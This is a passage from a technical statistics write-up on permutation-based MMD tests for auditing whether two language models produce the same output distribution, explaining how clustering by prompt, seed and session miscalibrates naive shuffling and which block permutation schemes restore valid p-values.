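V is the squared distance between the two arms' average features. In the separate-prompt layout, an arm's average contains G independent prompt effects and Gm independent residuals, so its variance is

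$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{G}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Gm}=\frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. It is the ratio of the variance to that of Gm unrelated outputs, so dividing the number of outputs by it gives an effective sample size. An arm of 250 outputs with m = 10 and ρ = 0.3 has a design effect of 3.7 and an effective sample size of about 68. The formula applies to any kind of cluster. In the earlier example of sticky routing, with sessions of 25 requests, ρ = 1 and the design effect is 25, so the standard deviation was five times as large as under independent routing.

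If the models are identical, the two arms' averages have the same mean, and the expected value of V is the sum of their variances:

$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\frac{2\sigma^2}{Gm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Naive permutation breaks up the clusters. It scatters each prompt's outputs across both arms, where most of the prompt effect cancels. For a given dataset, the average of V over all shuffles is 2/(Gm) times the pooled sample variance of the features. That variance is close to σ², so

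$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{shuffled}}]\approx\frac{2\sigma^2}{Gm}$$

When both arms come from the same model, the expected squared distance between them is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the value expected under shuffling. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, that ratio is about 3.7, so the test raises false alarms.

Psychologists call a related mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) explains that when an analysis leaves out one random source of variation, it attributes the variance from that source to another. The naive shuffle leaves out the prompts, so the auditor attributes the variance from the prompts to the models.

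In the same-prompt layout, both arms contain the same prompt effects, which cancel when the auditor subtracts one average from the other. Only the residuals are left:

$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{Gm}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{Gm}\,(1-\rho)$$

Shuffling single outputs doesn't preserve this cancellation, because it doesn't keep each prompt's outputs evenly split between the arms. The average V across shuffles is still about 2σ²/(Gm), so the ratio is about 1 − ρ and the test rejects too rarely.

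A single formula covers both cases. Give every output in the reference arm the label +1 and every output in the test arm −1. Let M be the number of outputs to a prompt in both arms together, and let r be the average product of the labels over pairs of those outputs. The ratio is then

$$1+(M-1)\,r\,\rho$$

In the separate-prompt layout, M = m and all outputs to a prompt have the same label, so r = 1. In the same-prompt layout, M = 2m. Each output has the same label as m − 1 of the other outputs to its prompt and the opposite label from the remaining m, so r = −1/(2m − 1) and the ratio is 1 − ρ. In the independent-draw layout, the labels are independent of the prompts, so r is zero on average and the ratio is 1 for any ρ.

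The test is unusable when a prompt-matching kernel is combined with the separate-prompt layout. Every pair of outputs with a nonzero kernel value lies within one arm, so no shuffle can give a larger statistic than the observed one. Unless outputs to the same prompt have nothing in common, the p-value will be at or near its minimum even when both arms come from the same model.

### Why the unbiased statistic is biased here

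The U-statistic does not solve the problem. It is unbiased, as people often call it, only if different outputs in an arm are independent, and it still counts the similarity between outputs to the same prompt. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) combines the U-statistic with free shuffling in a test of whether machine-generated works are distinctive.

In the separate-prompt layout, a share (m − 1)/(Gm − 1) of the pairs within an arm have the same prompt, and no pairs across the arms do. Each such pair adds $\sigma_u^2=\rho\sigma^2$ to the expected similarity, so for identical models

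$$\mathbb{E}[U]=\frac{2\rho\sigma^2(m-1)}{Gm-1}$$

In the same-prompt layout, a share 1/G of the pairs across the arms also have the same prompt. That is slightly more than the share within an arm, since an output can't be paired with itself, and the expectation becomes slightly negative:

$$\mathbb{E}[U]=-\frac{2\rho\sigma^2(G-1)}{G(Gm-1)}$$

U averages exactly zero over all naive shuffles in both layouts. But with G = 25, m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, its true expectation is 0.022σ² with separate prompts and −0.0023σ² with shared prompts.

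Even numbers this small matter because the null distribution is very narrow. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) notes that the squared MMD is a degenerate U-statistic when the two distributions are equal. Its random variation therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, not the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of outputs per arm. If the auditor adds prompts and keeps m fixed, the bias shrinks at the same rate, so it doesn't become negligible relative to the random variation. If all the variation is in a single feature direction, the shuffled U has a standard deviation of about 0.011σ², and a bias of 0.022σ² is nearly twice that.

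*Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that generate text by diffusion, warns about the extreme case of duplicating a file of samples, which leaves the empirical distribution unchanged but alters the U-statistic's correction for sample size. In the cat-and-dog example, this raises U from 1.5 to 2.5, while V stays at 3. But the benchmark keeps repeated outputs that were generated independently, because removing them would change the distribution under test.

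### Worked false-positive rates

Converting these ratios into rejection rates requires knowing the shape of the null distribution as well as its mean. The rates below are calculated assuming that the models are identical, that there are enough prompts for the arms' average features to be roughly normal, and that the variance is spread equally over d independent feature directions, each with the same ρ. The calculations ignore finite-sample corrections, which change the ratios by about 1% when G = 25 and m = 10.

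Under these assumptions, the shuffled V follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, multiplied by a constant. The real V follows the same distribution multiplied by the ratio as well. If $q_d$ is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution, a test at the 5% level rejects with probability

$$P\!\left(\chi^2_d>\frac{q_d}{\text{ratio}}\right)$$

With one direction, $q_1$ = 3.84. In the separate-prompt layout with m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the ratio is 3.7, so the test rejects when a chi-squared variable exceeds 3.84/3.7 = 1.04, and the false-positive rate is 31%. With shared prompts, the ratio is 0.7, so the cutoff is 3.84/0.7 = 5.49 and the false-positive rate is 1.9%.

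| m | ρ | Design effect | Separate prompts, 1 direction | Separate prompts, 10 directions | Same prompts, 1 direction | Same prompts, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 31% | 89% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 16% | 47% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.9 | 55% | over 99% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

The ratio does not depend on the number of prompts. An auditor who goes from 25 prompts per arm to 250, with ten outputs for each, still gets false alarms about 31% of the time in the separate-prompt layout with one direction. More outputs per prompt raise the false-positive rate in that layout, because they reduce the residual noise but leave the prompt effects unchanged. Shuffling single outputs treats the extra outputs as independent, so the shuffled arms end up closer together than the real ones. With 100 outputs per prompt, even a ρ of 0.1 gives a false-positive rate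 of 55%. In the same-prompt layout, the ratio depends only on ρ.

Richer kernels make both errors larger. A kernel that tracks many features adds up many squared differences, whose random variations partly cancel, so V varies less relative to its mean. The 5% threshold is 3.84 times the average shuffled value with one direction, 1.83 times with ten equal directions, and 1.24 times with 100. A ratio of 1.9 therefore produces a 16% false-positive rate with one direction but more than 99% with 100. When the ratio is below 1, the reduced variation makes the real V less likely to reach the threshold. Real kernels spread their variance unequally across directions, and ρ can differ from one direction to another, so ten equal directions only approximate a moderately rich kernel.

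The low false-positive rates in the same-prompt layout come with a loss of power. Suppose a correctly calibrated test would detect a certain change 80% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, naive permutation detects it about 68% of the time with one direction and 46% with ten.

### Prompts that affect the two models differently

The ratio 1 − ρ assumes that the prompt effects cancel completely, which requires the fixed-prompt null to hold. Under the prompt-population null, they may cancel only in part. Let c be the correlation between the two models' prompt effects, and suppose the kernel compares only the responses. In the same-prompt layout the ratio is then

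$$1-\rho+m\rho(1-c)$$

If c = 1, the prompt effects cancel and the ratio is 1 − ρ. If c = 0, sharing the prompts has no benefit and the ratio is the full design effect. The ratio equals 1 at c = 1 − 1/m, so with ten outputs per prompt, naive permutation rejects the prompt-population null too often if c is below 0.9. At c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, the ratio is 2.2 and the false-positive rate with one direction is about 19%. These rejections would be correct under the fixed-prompt null.

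Clusters other than prompts can also reverse the direction of the error. If each arm of a same-prompt audit consists of separate server sessions with 25 outputs each, and sessions account for a share $\rho_s$ of the variance, the ratio under the fixed-prompt null becomes $1-\rho+24\rho_s$. With ρ = 0.3, a session share of just over 1% brings the ratio back to 1. An auditor could then observe the correct false-positive rate only because two violations cancel, and the rate could become incorrect when the provider changes its routing.

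### How large ρ is for model answers

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. The data come from an earlier study that asked three models 250 questions, five times each, and counted the brands named in each answer. For Gemini, the variance of the log counts was 0.378 between questions and 0.069 between answers to the same question, so ρ = 0.378/0.447, or about 0.85. For GPT-5.2 and Perplexity, ρ was 0.88 and 0.80. The raw counts show the same pattern, with a variance that averaged 0.17 to 0.31 times the mean among answers to one question, depending on the model, but 1.40 to 1.54 times the mean when all questions were pooled.

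At ρ = 0.85 and ten outputs per prompt, the design effect is about 8.6. For a test with this one feature, the calculation above gives a false-positive rate of about 50% with separate prompts and less than one in a million with shared prompts. With shared prompts, a change that a calibrated test would detect in 80% of audits would be detected in only 1.5%.

When the prompts were five versions of one question about gifts, ρ was only 0.07 for Gemini. This estimate comes from 50 answers, and the data are compatible with no prompt effect. Rewording a question should change the answer less than asking about another subject does, which would explain the lower ρ. Gao and colleagues' mix of Wikipedia passages in five languages is much closer to 250 distinct questions than to five paraphrases.

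The brand-count values of ρ are probably higher than an auditor would find for a kernel on long texts, because a brand count ignores wording, which varies between answers even when the content doesn't. A low temperature may also have raised them, since it makes repeated answers more alike. Żatuchin gives a temperature of 0.3 for the studies, but the records do not confirm it for the gift questions. The figures come from a corrected version of the paper, after the first version mistakenly reported some results from synthetic data. Żatuchin's company sells a product that includes the method.

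*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found a lower intraclass correlation of 0.171 across 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. The responses to each prompt came from eight model variants under three guardrail conditions, which probably lowered the correlation. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the confidence intervals in the audit's main analysis were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main differences between model generations survived a reanalysis by prompt. Even a ρ of 0.171 would produce false alarms about 22% of the time with one direction, if the arms used separate prompts and ten outputs per prompt.

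### Error rates measured on clustered data

No one appears to have published the false-positive rate of naive MMD permutation tests on language model outputs clustered by prompt. Trials that compare a model with itself could measure it. The closest evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have simulated clustered data with no real effect and counted how often tests rejected the null hypothesis.

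*Multi-level block permutation* simulated small sibling studies, with 27 or 36 people in nine families, and tested whether a measurement was related to a predictor. At the 5% level, free shuffling gave false positives between 6.2% and 10.4% of the time when both the measurement and the predictor were correlated within families. When either was independent, the rate stayed at about 5%. The label formula predicts this pattern, with the predictor as the arm label. Under that formula, clustering in the outcome doesn't raise the false-positive rate if the labels are unrelated to the clusters. Shuffles that respected the family structure kept the rate at 5% in every case.

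The problem also showed up in brain scans of about 500 people, many of them siblings or twins. Free shuffling produced significant links between height, weight or body mass index and the thickness or area of four small regions of the cortex. None of these links remained significant when the shuffling preserved the family structure. The false-positive rate can be inflated far more in time series, where *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* reported at least one false positive among 500 variables in 81% of simulations.

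Regressions and t-tests that ignore clusters don't shuffle anything, but they get the variance wrong in the same way, so they are a useful check on the design effect. *Life After Bootstrap* (Toulis, 2019) simulated regressions with 10 to 20 clusters of 30 points each, where the errors had a within-cluster correlation of 1/2. When the predictor was normally distributed and had the same within-cluster correlation, ordinary regression rejected a true null 48% to 49% of the time at the 5% level. The label formula gives a ratio of 1 + 29 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 8.25 for this case, which implies a rate of 49.5%. With a skewed predictor, the measured rates were 38% to 42%. Permuting residuals within clusters brought the rate back to about 5% in both cases.

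In *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data*, Chen, Liu and Zidek (2020) studied surveys that replace a few clusters each year and keep the rest, as when engineers monitor the strength of lumber from a changing panel of mills. Each cluster has a lasting effect, which mostly cancels when successive years are compared, and a new effect each year, which doesn't. In the simulations, t-tests and rank-based Wilcoxon tests that ignored the clusters had false-positive rates between 8.8% and 21.8% at the 5% level. The rate was higher with ten observations per cluster than with five. Applying the variance calculation to the same settings gives rates between about 10% and 19%. Computing p-values for the same statistics by permuting whole clusters gave rates between 4.0% and 6.4%.

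The test most closely related to the MMD in this literature comes from microbiome research and checks whether people with similar gut bacteria also have similar values of some trait. In *A Distance-Based Kernel Association Test Based on the Generalized Linear Mixed Model*, Koh, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated 20 or 50 clusters of two to four measurements on 856 types of bacteria. They ran OMiRKAT, a kernel test that treats all measurements as independent, at the 5% level on traits with no link to the bacteria.

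| Within-cluster correlation | Continuous trait, 20 clusters | Continuous trait, 50 clusters | Binary trait, 20 clusters | Binary trait, 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 24% | 38% | 7% | 9% |
| 1/2 | 80% | 97% | 20% | 30% |
| 3/5 | 97% | over 99% | 41% | 62% |

With at most four measurements per cluster and a correlation of 3/5, the design effect cannot exceed 2.8. With a single feature direction, that would give a false-positive rate of at most 24%. The rates for continuous traits were much higher, as expected from a kernel that combines many directions, although a confounding variable in the simulation may also have contributed. The choice of statistic mattered too, since aMiAD, another test that ignored the clusters, stayed below 9% on the same data. Koh and colleagues' own kernel test, which models the clusters and permutes in a way that preserves the cluster structure, had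 rates between 4.5% and 5.3%.

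## Permuting by prompt instead of by output

Naive permutation fails because the auditor collects outputs in groups, by prompt, but shuffles them individually. The remedy is to keep each prompt's outputs together when shuffling. The kernel, the statistic and the p-value formula stay the same, and only the set of permitted rearrangements changes.

Statisticians call this block permutation, but several procedures share the name. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes shuffling observations within each block from exchanging intact blocks. In a comparison of two models, there are two ways to exchange blocks, depending on whether the models share prompts, so an auditor has three schemes in all.

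### Three schemes and their conditions

Within-prompt permutation suits the same-prompt layout. For each prompt, the auditor pools the outputs from both arms, shuffles them, and returns to each arm as many as it had before. After doing this for every prompt, the auditor recomputes the statistic. This tests the fixed-prompt null. The exact condition is that reordering the outputs to any prompt leaves the joint distribution of all the outputs unchanged. This condition holds if the two models have the same output distribution on every prompt and the outputs are independent given their prompts. It can fail if, for example, all of one arm's outputs to a prompt came from a single server session.

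Label swap by prompt also suits the same-prompt layout. The auditor flips a coin for each prompt and, on heads, swaps the two arms' complete sets of outputs for that prompt. The test is exact if making this swap for any selection of prompts leaves the joint distribution of the outputs unchanged. Outputs within a set may depend on one another in any way, provided the other arm's set has the same kind of dependence. For example, if each arm answers each prompt in one session of ten requests, the test is still exact under the fixed-prompt null even when the ten outputs are near copies of each other.

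Whole-prompt permutation is for the separate-prompt layout. The auditor pools the prompts, shuffles them, and assigns half to each arm, keeping each prompt's outputs together. The test requires that reordering these sets of outputs leave their joint distribution unchanged. This holds if both arms' prompts are independent draws from one population and a random prompt's full set of m outputs has the same joint distribution under both models. It also holds under the fixed-prompt null if the auditor splits a single list of prompts between the models at random. Under that null, the choice of model doesn't affect the distribution of a prompt's outputs, so the random split justifies the shuffle even if the list is not a sample from any population.

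The choice between shuffling within blocks and across them depends on whether the arm label varies inside a block. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (Manage, Accorsi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies this rule to microbiome studies, where researchers take many samples from each person. The software shuffles labels within people if the label changes from sample to sample, as daycare attendance does, and across people if it never changes, as with a baby's mode of delivery. It stops with an error if a model contains labels of both kinds.

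PERMANOVA, the test in their title, compares groups using only the distances between observations. It is closer to the MMD than it looks. If the distance between two outputs is the distance between their kernel features, the between-group sum of squares is

$$SS_A=\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b}\,V$$

The total sum of squares does not change when the auditor shuffles, so the PERMANOVA statistic increases with V, and the two tests give the same permutation p-value. The warnings in the PERMANOVA literature therefore apply directly to MMD audits. One is that adding the person to the model as a covariate, a common fix, does not properly account for repeated measurements.

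Permuting at the wrong level can also make a test useless. In the separate-prompt layout, all of a prompt's outputs are in the same arm, so permuting labels within a prompt changes nothing.

### One data set under each scheme

Suppose two models answer four sensitive prompts three times each, and the auditor records only whether each answer is a refusal.

| Refusals out of 3 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Total |
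|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference arm | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 of 12 |
| Test arm | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 12 |

Suppose the kernel is 1 when two answers are both refusals or both non-refusals, and 0 otherwise, regardless of their prompts. V is then twice the squared difference in refusal rates, 2 × (5/12)² ≈ 0.35. A shuffle gives a V at least this large when the arms' refusal totals differ by at least 5.

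Prompt 1 has five refusals among its six answers, so within-prompt permutation puts three in one arm and two in the other, and each arm is equally likely to get the extra refusal. The same goes for prompt 2, and for the single refusal to prompt 4. The two refusals to prompt 3 both land in the reference arm with probability 1/5 and both in the test arm with probability 1/5. A total difference of 5 requires all four prompts to have more refusals in the same arm, which has probability 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2) = 1/20, so p = 0.05.

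Swapping labels changes only the signs of the four differences, 1, 1, 2 and 1. Two of the 16 sign patterns give a total of 5 or −5, so p = 2/16 = 0.125.

Permuting whole prompts requires a small change to the example. Suppose the same eight groups of three answers came from eight different prompts, four in each arm. There are 70 ways to split the eight prompts into two arms of four, and the totals differ by at least 5 in 16 of them, so p = 16/70 = 0.23.

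| Scheme | Layout | Possible rearrangements | At least as extreme | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive permutation | either | 2,704,156 | 269,152 | 0.10 |
| Within-prompt permutation | same-prompt | 160,000 | 8,000 | 0.05 |
| Label swap by prompt | same-prompt | 16 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Whole-prompt permutation | separate-prompt | 70 | 16 | 0.23 |

Naive permutation gives a p-value of 0.10 in both layouts because it ignores the prompts. This overstates the evidence if the arms had separate prompts and understates it if they shared prompts. The label swap gives a larger p-value than within-prompt permutation because, with four prompts, its p-value cannot go below 0.125.

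### When only the average matters

If the auditor cares only about the prompt-population null, the two schemes for the same-prompt layout behave differently, and within-prompt permutation is the wrong one to use. In the earlier case, where ρ = 0.3, m = 10 and the two models' prompt effects have a correlation of 0.5, the real V averages about 2.8 times the shuffled V with a response-only kernel. With one feature direction, the within-prompt test rejects about 24% of the time at the 5% level, even though the models agree on average. Naive permutation does slightly better, at 19%.

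Label swaps avoid most of this error because they change only the direction of each prompt's difference. They are exact if the pair of output sets for a randomly drawn prompt has the same joint distribution after a swap. The earlier medical and legal prompts meet this condition, since each model refuses 20% of the time on one prompt and never on the other. But the prompt-population null does not guarantee it. For example, with three equally common types of prompt, model P might refuse one type 30% of the time and the other two never, while model Q refuses all three 10% of the time. Both models refuse 10% of the time on average, but swapping their labels changes the joint distribution. Label swaps are then only approximate, but the approximation improves with more prompts because the swapped differences have the same average squared size as the real ones.

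Permuting whole prompts also requires more than equal average outputs, because each prompt's set of outputs must be exchangeable between the arms. A model that always answers "yes" to half of all prompts and "no" to the rest has the same average as a model that answers every prompt at random, but its sets are not exchangeable with the other model's because all its outputs for a given prompt are the same. This has a limited effect on the test when both arms have the same number of prompts, since the shuffled V and the real V still have nearly the same average.

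### How the kernel limits the choice

Let $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ be the average response features of the two arms' outputs to prompt i, with G prompts and equal counts. With a response-only kernel,

$$V=\Bigl\lVert \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(\bar a_i-\bar b_i)\Bigr\rVert^2$$

and with a prompt-matching kernel,

$$V=\frac1{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\lVert \bar a_i-\bar b_i\rVert^2$$

A label swap reverses the sign of $\bar a_i-\bar b_i$. This can change the value of the first formula, because differences that pointed the same way may now cancel, but not the second, because a vector and its negative have the same length. Every label swap therefore leaves V unchanged, so the p-value is always 1, however different the models are. The U-statistic has the same problem. So does whole-prompt permutation, because a prompt-matching kernel compares outputs only within a prompt, and moving a prompt to the other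 arm leaves those comparisons unchanged.

This matters because Gao and colleagues chose a prompt-matching kernel, and later work on language models has followed them. Wang and colleagues use a strict version, which equals 1 only if two outputs come from the same template and call the same tool. Their statistic is the squared distance between two lists, each giving the share of outputs for every pair of template and tool. An auditor who switched such a test from naive permutation to label swaps because outputs cluster by prompt would replace a miscalibrated test with one that never rejects.

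A prompt-matching kernel needs within-prompt permutation, which Wang and colleagues use. Within-prompt permutation would also suit the data of Zeng and colleagues, who collected ten outputs for each of 25 prompts. If the outputs to a prompt are not independent, the auditor can permute smaller blocks within the prompt, such as sessions. But each arm then needs at least two independent blocks per prompt, because with one block per arm, the only possible permutation is to swap the two arms' labels.

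The kernel also determines which differences count as evidence. In the refusal example, the prompt-matching version of V depends on the sum of the squared differences, 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 7. Prompts 1, 2 and 4 contribute 1 each under every within-prompt shuffle, and prompt 3 contributes 4 with probability 2/5, so p = 0.4. The response-only kernel gave p = 0.05 from the same answers and shuffles because it adds up shifts in a common direction, and the test model refused less often on all four prompts. A prompt-matching kernel ignores whether the shifts are in the same direction, which is an advantage when they are not, as with the medical and legal prompts.

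### The smallest possible p-value

Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the smallest possible p-value is 1/n! when a test uses all reorderings of n observations. The minimum is much higher in a two-sample test, because many reorderings produce the same two arms. It doubles when the arms are the same size, since swapping them leaves the MMD unchanged.

There are 2^G patterns of label swaps for G prompts, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^G. For whole-prompt permutation with G prompts per arm, it is 2/C(2G, G), where C(2G, G) is the number of ways to choose G prompts from 2G.

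| Prompts per arm | Label swap by prompt | Whole-prompt permutation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 |

A test at the 5% level can therefore never reject with five shared prompts, no matter how many outputs the auditor collects for each. It needs at least six shared prompts, or four separate ones per arm. Whole-prompt permutation has a lower floor in the table only because it uses twice as many prompts in total. With 25 shared prompts, the floor is about 6 in 100 million, which is too small to matter.

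With G prompts and m outputs per prompt in each arm, the smallest possible p-value from within-prompt permutation is 2/C(2m, m)^G for a response-only kernel, which is tiny for most audits. A prompt-matching kernel raises this minimum to (2/C(2m, m))^G, because exchanging the arms' outputs on any one prompt then leaves the statistic unchanged. At m = 1 the minimum is 1, so an audit with one output per prompt in each arm cannot use a prompt-matching kernel. At m = 2 it is 1/3^G, so three prompts are enough to reach 0.037.

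When there are only a few dozen rearrangements, enumerating them is better than sampling. The algorithm printed by Manage and colleagues counts only shuffles that strictly exceed the observed value, so it leaves out ties. With three prompts per arm there are ten distinct splits, and if the models are identical, the observed split is the most extreme one time in ten. The correct p-value is then 0.10, but strict counting gives 1/(B + 1), or 0.001 with B = 999 shuffles. The false-positive rate at the 5% level is therefore about 10%.

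### Shared seeds, decoding settings and sessions

If both arms use the same seeds, the auditor should pair each output with the one from the other arm that has the same prompt and seed, then flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two outputs. This test is exact if the two outputs in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution given their prompt and seed, even if the auditor reuses a seed across many prompts. Plain within-prompt permutation breaks up the pairs and so rejects too rarely.

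Pairs with identical outputs contribute nothing to the test. If 240 of 250 pairs match exactly, only swaps in the other ten can change the statistic, and with a response-only kernel the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^10, or about 0.002. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying which model a provider runs, distinguishes tests of the output distribution, such as Gao and colleagues', from checks that condition on a shared seed. Swapping outputs within pairs falls between the two, because it tests for a difference in distribution but uses the seeds to remove noise the arms share.

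Decoding settings that vary within the arms are simpler to handle. The auditor treats each combination of prompt and setting as a separate stratum, and the null hypothesis becomes that the models have the same output distribution for every prompt at every setting.

Sessions nested within prompts add another level to the permutation scheme. Suppose each arm answers each prompt in two sessions of five requests. Outputs from the same session may depend on each other, so the auditor moves whole sessions, and only between arms on the same prompt. Each prompt then has C(4, 2) = 6 arrangements, compared with C(20, 10) = 184,756 if single outputs were permuted. *Multi-level block permutation* gives general rules for nested data. The researcher draws the data as a tree and may exchange two branches only if they have the same size and the same internal dependence. The total number of rearrangements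 is the product of the numbers possible at each branching point.

These restrictions reduce power somewhat when they are unnecessary. In simulations with independent data, *Multi-level block permutation* found a slight but consistent loss of power compared with free shuffling. The loss was larger when the restrictions kept more observations in place, and less noticeable in larger samples. An auditor who suspects that sessions matter is usually better off accepting this loss, because even a small session effect can inflate the false-positive rate when sessions are long.

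### Crossed prompt and seed effects

Seeds are not always nested in prompts. If the reference arm runs seeds 1 to 10 on each of 25 prompts and the test arm runs seeds 11 to 20 on the same prompts, the outputs form a table with 25 rows, one for each prompt, and 20 columns, one for each seed. Permuting within prompts accounts for the dependence between outputs that share a prompt, but it can assign outputs that share a seed to different arms.

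Guo, Toulis and Wang (2026), in *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering*, study regressions on tables like this, such as trade flows between importing and exporting countries. They assume that the errors keep the same joint distribution if someone reorders the rows or the columns. The assumption holds, for example, if each error is the sum of a row effect, a column effect and a leftover part, each drawn independently from its own distribution:

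$$\varepsilon_{ij}=\eta_i+\xi_j+u_{ij}$$

Their test reorders whole rows and whole columns, so values that shared a row or column still do. They prove that it controls the false-positive rate at any sample size, without assumptions about the distribution of the covariates.

In the audit, the auditor should therefore move whole seeds. Each shuffle assigns ten of the 20 columns, each with all 25 of its outputs, to the reference arm. Both arms keep ten outputs per prompt, so the prompt effects still cancel, and outputs from the same seed stay together. This shuffle works with a prompt-matching kernel because the outputs to each prompt change arms. There are 184,756 ways to pick the columns, so the smallest p-value is about 0.00001. The auditor can treat sessions that run through the whole prompt list the same way.

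If the arms instead have separate prompts but share their seeds, the auditor moves whole rows. If the arms differ in both prompts and seeds, no useful shuffle remains. Moving a prompt to the other arm would require its outputs under that arm's seeds, which the auditor never collected. The only rearrangements that keep every row and column intact either reorder outputs within an arm or swap the two arms entirely, and neither changes the MMD. An auditor who expects seed effects should therefore have the arms share either prompts or seeds.

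Crossed effects also reduce the information in a table. Guo and colleagues find that when rows and columns have their own effects, an effect is about as hard to detect with n² observations in n rows and n columns as with n independent observations. Without row and column effects, all n² observations count.

Parts of their procedure are unnecessary for a simple audit. They remove the influence of other covariates, and to keep the test valid they compare the shuffled statistics with the smallest of several versions of the observed statistic, which makes the test conservative. They also use a set of permutations small enough to run through completely. They build it by cutting the list of rows or columns into shorter lists of equal length and rotating each by the same number of places. An auditor with no covariates can sample directly from all the column choices.

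### Unequal numbers of outputs

API errors and rate limits often leave some prompts with fewer outputs than planned. Within-prompt permutation can still be used, because it keeps each arm's count for each prompt and its exactness condition does not depend on those counts.

The schemes that move whole sets are stricter about set size. The average of ten outputs varies less than the average of four, so exchanging the two sets changes the joint distribution even if the models are identical. One option is to exchange only sets of equal size, following the tree rule in *Multi-level block permutation*. Another is to cut every set to a common size by dropping outputs at random. Guo and colleagues do this by setting a threshold, discarding cells with fewer observations, and trimming the rest down to it. A low threshold keeps more cells but discards more observations from each, and a high one does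 the reverse, so they recommend searching for the value that loses the fewest observations overall.

Random trimming makes the p-value depend on which outputs the auditor dropped. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure and taking the median p-value, but the median has a weaker guarantee than a single p-value. Under the null hypothesis, each p-value is at most α with probability at most α. The median is at most α only if at least half of the p-values are, which can happen with probability up to 2α.

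Missing cells do more damage in a crossed table because the shuffle needs complete rows and columns. If each cell is missing with a fixed probability, the largest complete block in an n-by-n table has only about log n rows and columns. An auditor should therefore repeat failed requests rather than discard them.

Variance can differ between prompts even with equal counts, because a model may answer some prompts almost identically every time and others very differently. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation Inference with a Finite Number of Heterogeneous Clusters*, calculates how much this can distort a permutation test that compares the averages of two groups of clusters. The method assumes that each cluster's estimate is roughly normal, with a common mean under the null and any variance. It keeps the ordinary permutation p-value but compares it with a stricter threshold. For a one-sided test at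 the 5% level, the threshold is 0.0158 with five clusters per group and 0.0227 with six. At the 10% level, it is 0.0953 with 12 per group, so the correction becomes very small as the number of clusters grows. These thresholds apply to a single feature, such as the refusal rate, and no one has tabulated them for the MMD.

Neither simple case applies when prompts appear in both arms in very uneven proportions. *A Permutation Test on Complex Sample Data* (Toth, 2017) proposes a "pseudopermutation" test for survey data of this kind. It estimates each cluster's effect by the cluster's average, shuffles these effects among clusters, and separately shuffles the residuals within each cluster. The shuffled data can contain values that were never observed, so the test is not exact, but it becomes accurate as the clusters grow.

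Toth applied it to 50,762 American households in 115 clusters, comparing those whose main earner had a college degree with those whose main earner did not. Shuffling individual households gave p-values of zero for differences in income, tobacco use, family size and vehicle ownership. Adjusting for clusters left the p-values for income and tobacco use at zero but raised those for family size to 0.31 and vehicle ownership to 0.39. In simulations where every member of a cluster had the same label, the adjusted test had 54% power with a sample of 20 clusters, close to the 56% that an ordinary t-test would have had with 20 independent observations. When each arm has its own prompts and prompt effects are this strong, power depends mainly on the number of prompts.

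### Why the rearrangements must form a group

The proof of exactness depends on the rearrangements forming a group, and they do in all three schemes. Swapping a prompt's labels twice restores the original data, and making two patterns of swaps in a row gives another pattern of swaps. Shuffles within prompts and shuffles of whole prompts combine in the same way.

A balanced permutation moves exactly half of each arm's outputs to the other arm. Every shuffled arm is then an even mix of the two models, which makes any real difference between them stand out more. But in the arrangement as collected, no outputs have switched arms, so the auditor compares it with a set that does not include it.

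The cat-and-dog example has only two balanced splits, with U = 0 and U = −1.5. The observed value of 1.5 exceeds both, so the plain proportion of shuffles that reach it is zero. With four exchangeable outputs and no ties, each of the three possible splits is equally likely to be the observed one. The observed split therefore has the highest statistic one time in three, and the test rejects at least that often when the models are identical.

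Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, bound the false-positive rate for tests that compare the data with artificial copies, such as those made by shuffling. The rate is at most 2α for any number of copies if three conditions hold. First, under the null, the data and a copy are independent draws from the same distribution given some hidden variable. Second, the copies are independent of each other given the data. Third, the auditor fixed the statistic in advance.

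Balanced permutations come close to satisfying this condition but do not quite meet it. For two equal arms with n outputs in total, where n is a multiple of four, Barber and Ramdas prove that

$$P(p\le\alpha)\le 2\alpha\Bigl(1-\frac1{\mathrm{Bal}_n}\Bigr)+\frac{2}{\mathrm{Bal}_n}$$

Here $\mathrm{Bal}_n$ is the largest number of permutations that are all balanced relative to one another. It is at most n − 1. It probably equals n − 1 for every such n, but that depends on an unproved conjecture about a type of matrix. With 500 outputs, $\mathrm{Bal}_n$ = 499 and α = 0.05, the bound is 10.4%. For very small α the last term dominates, so p-values below about 1/n may mean little.

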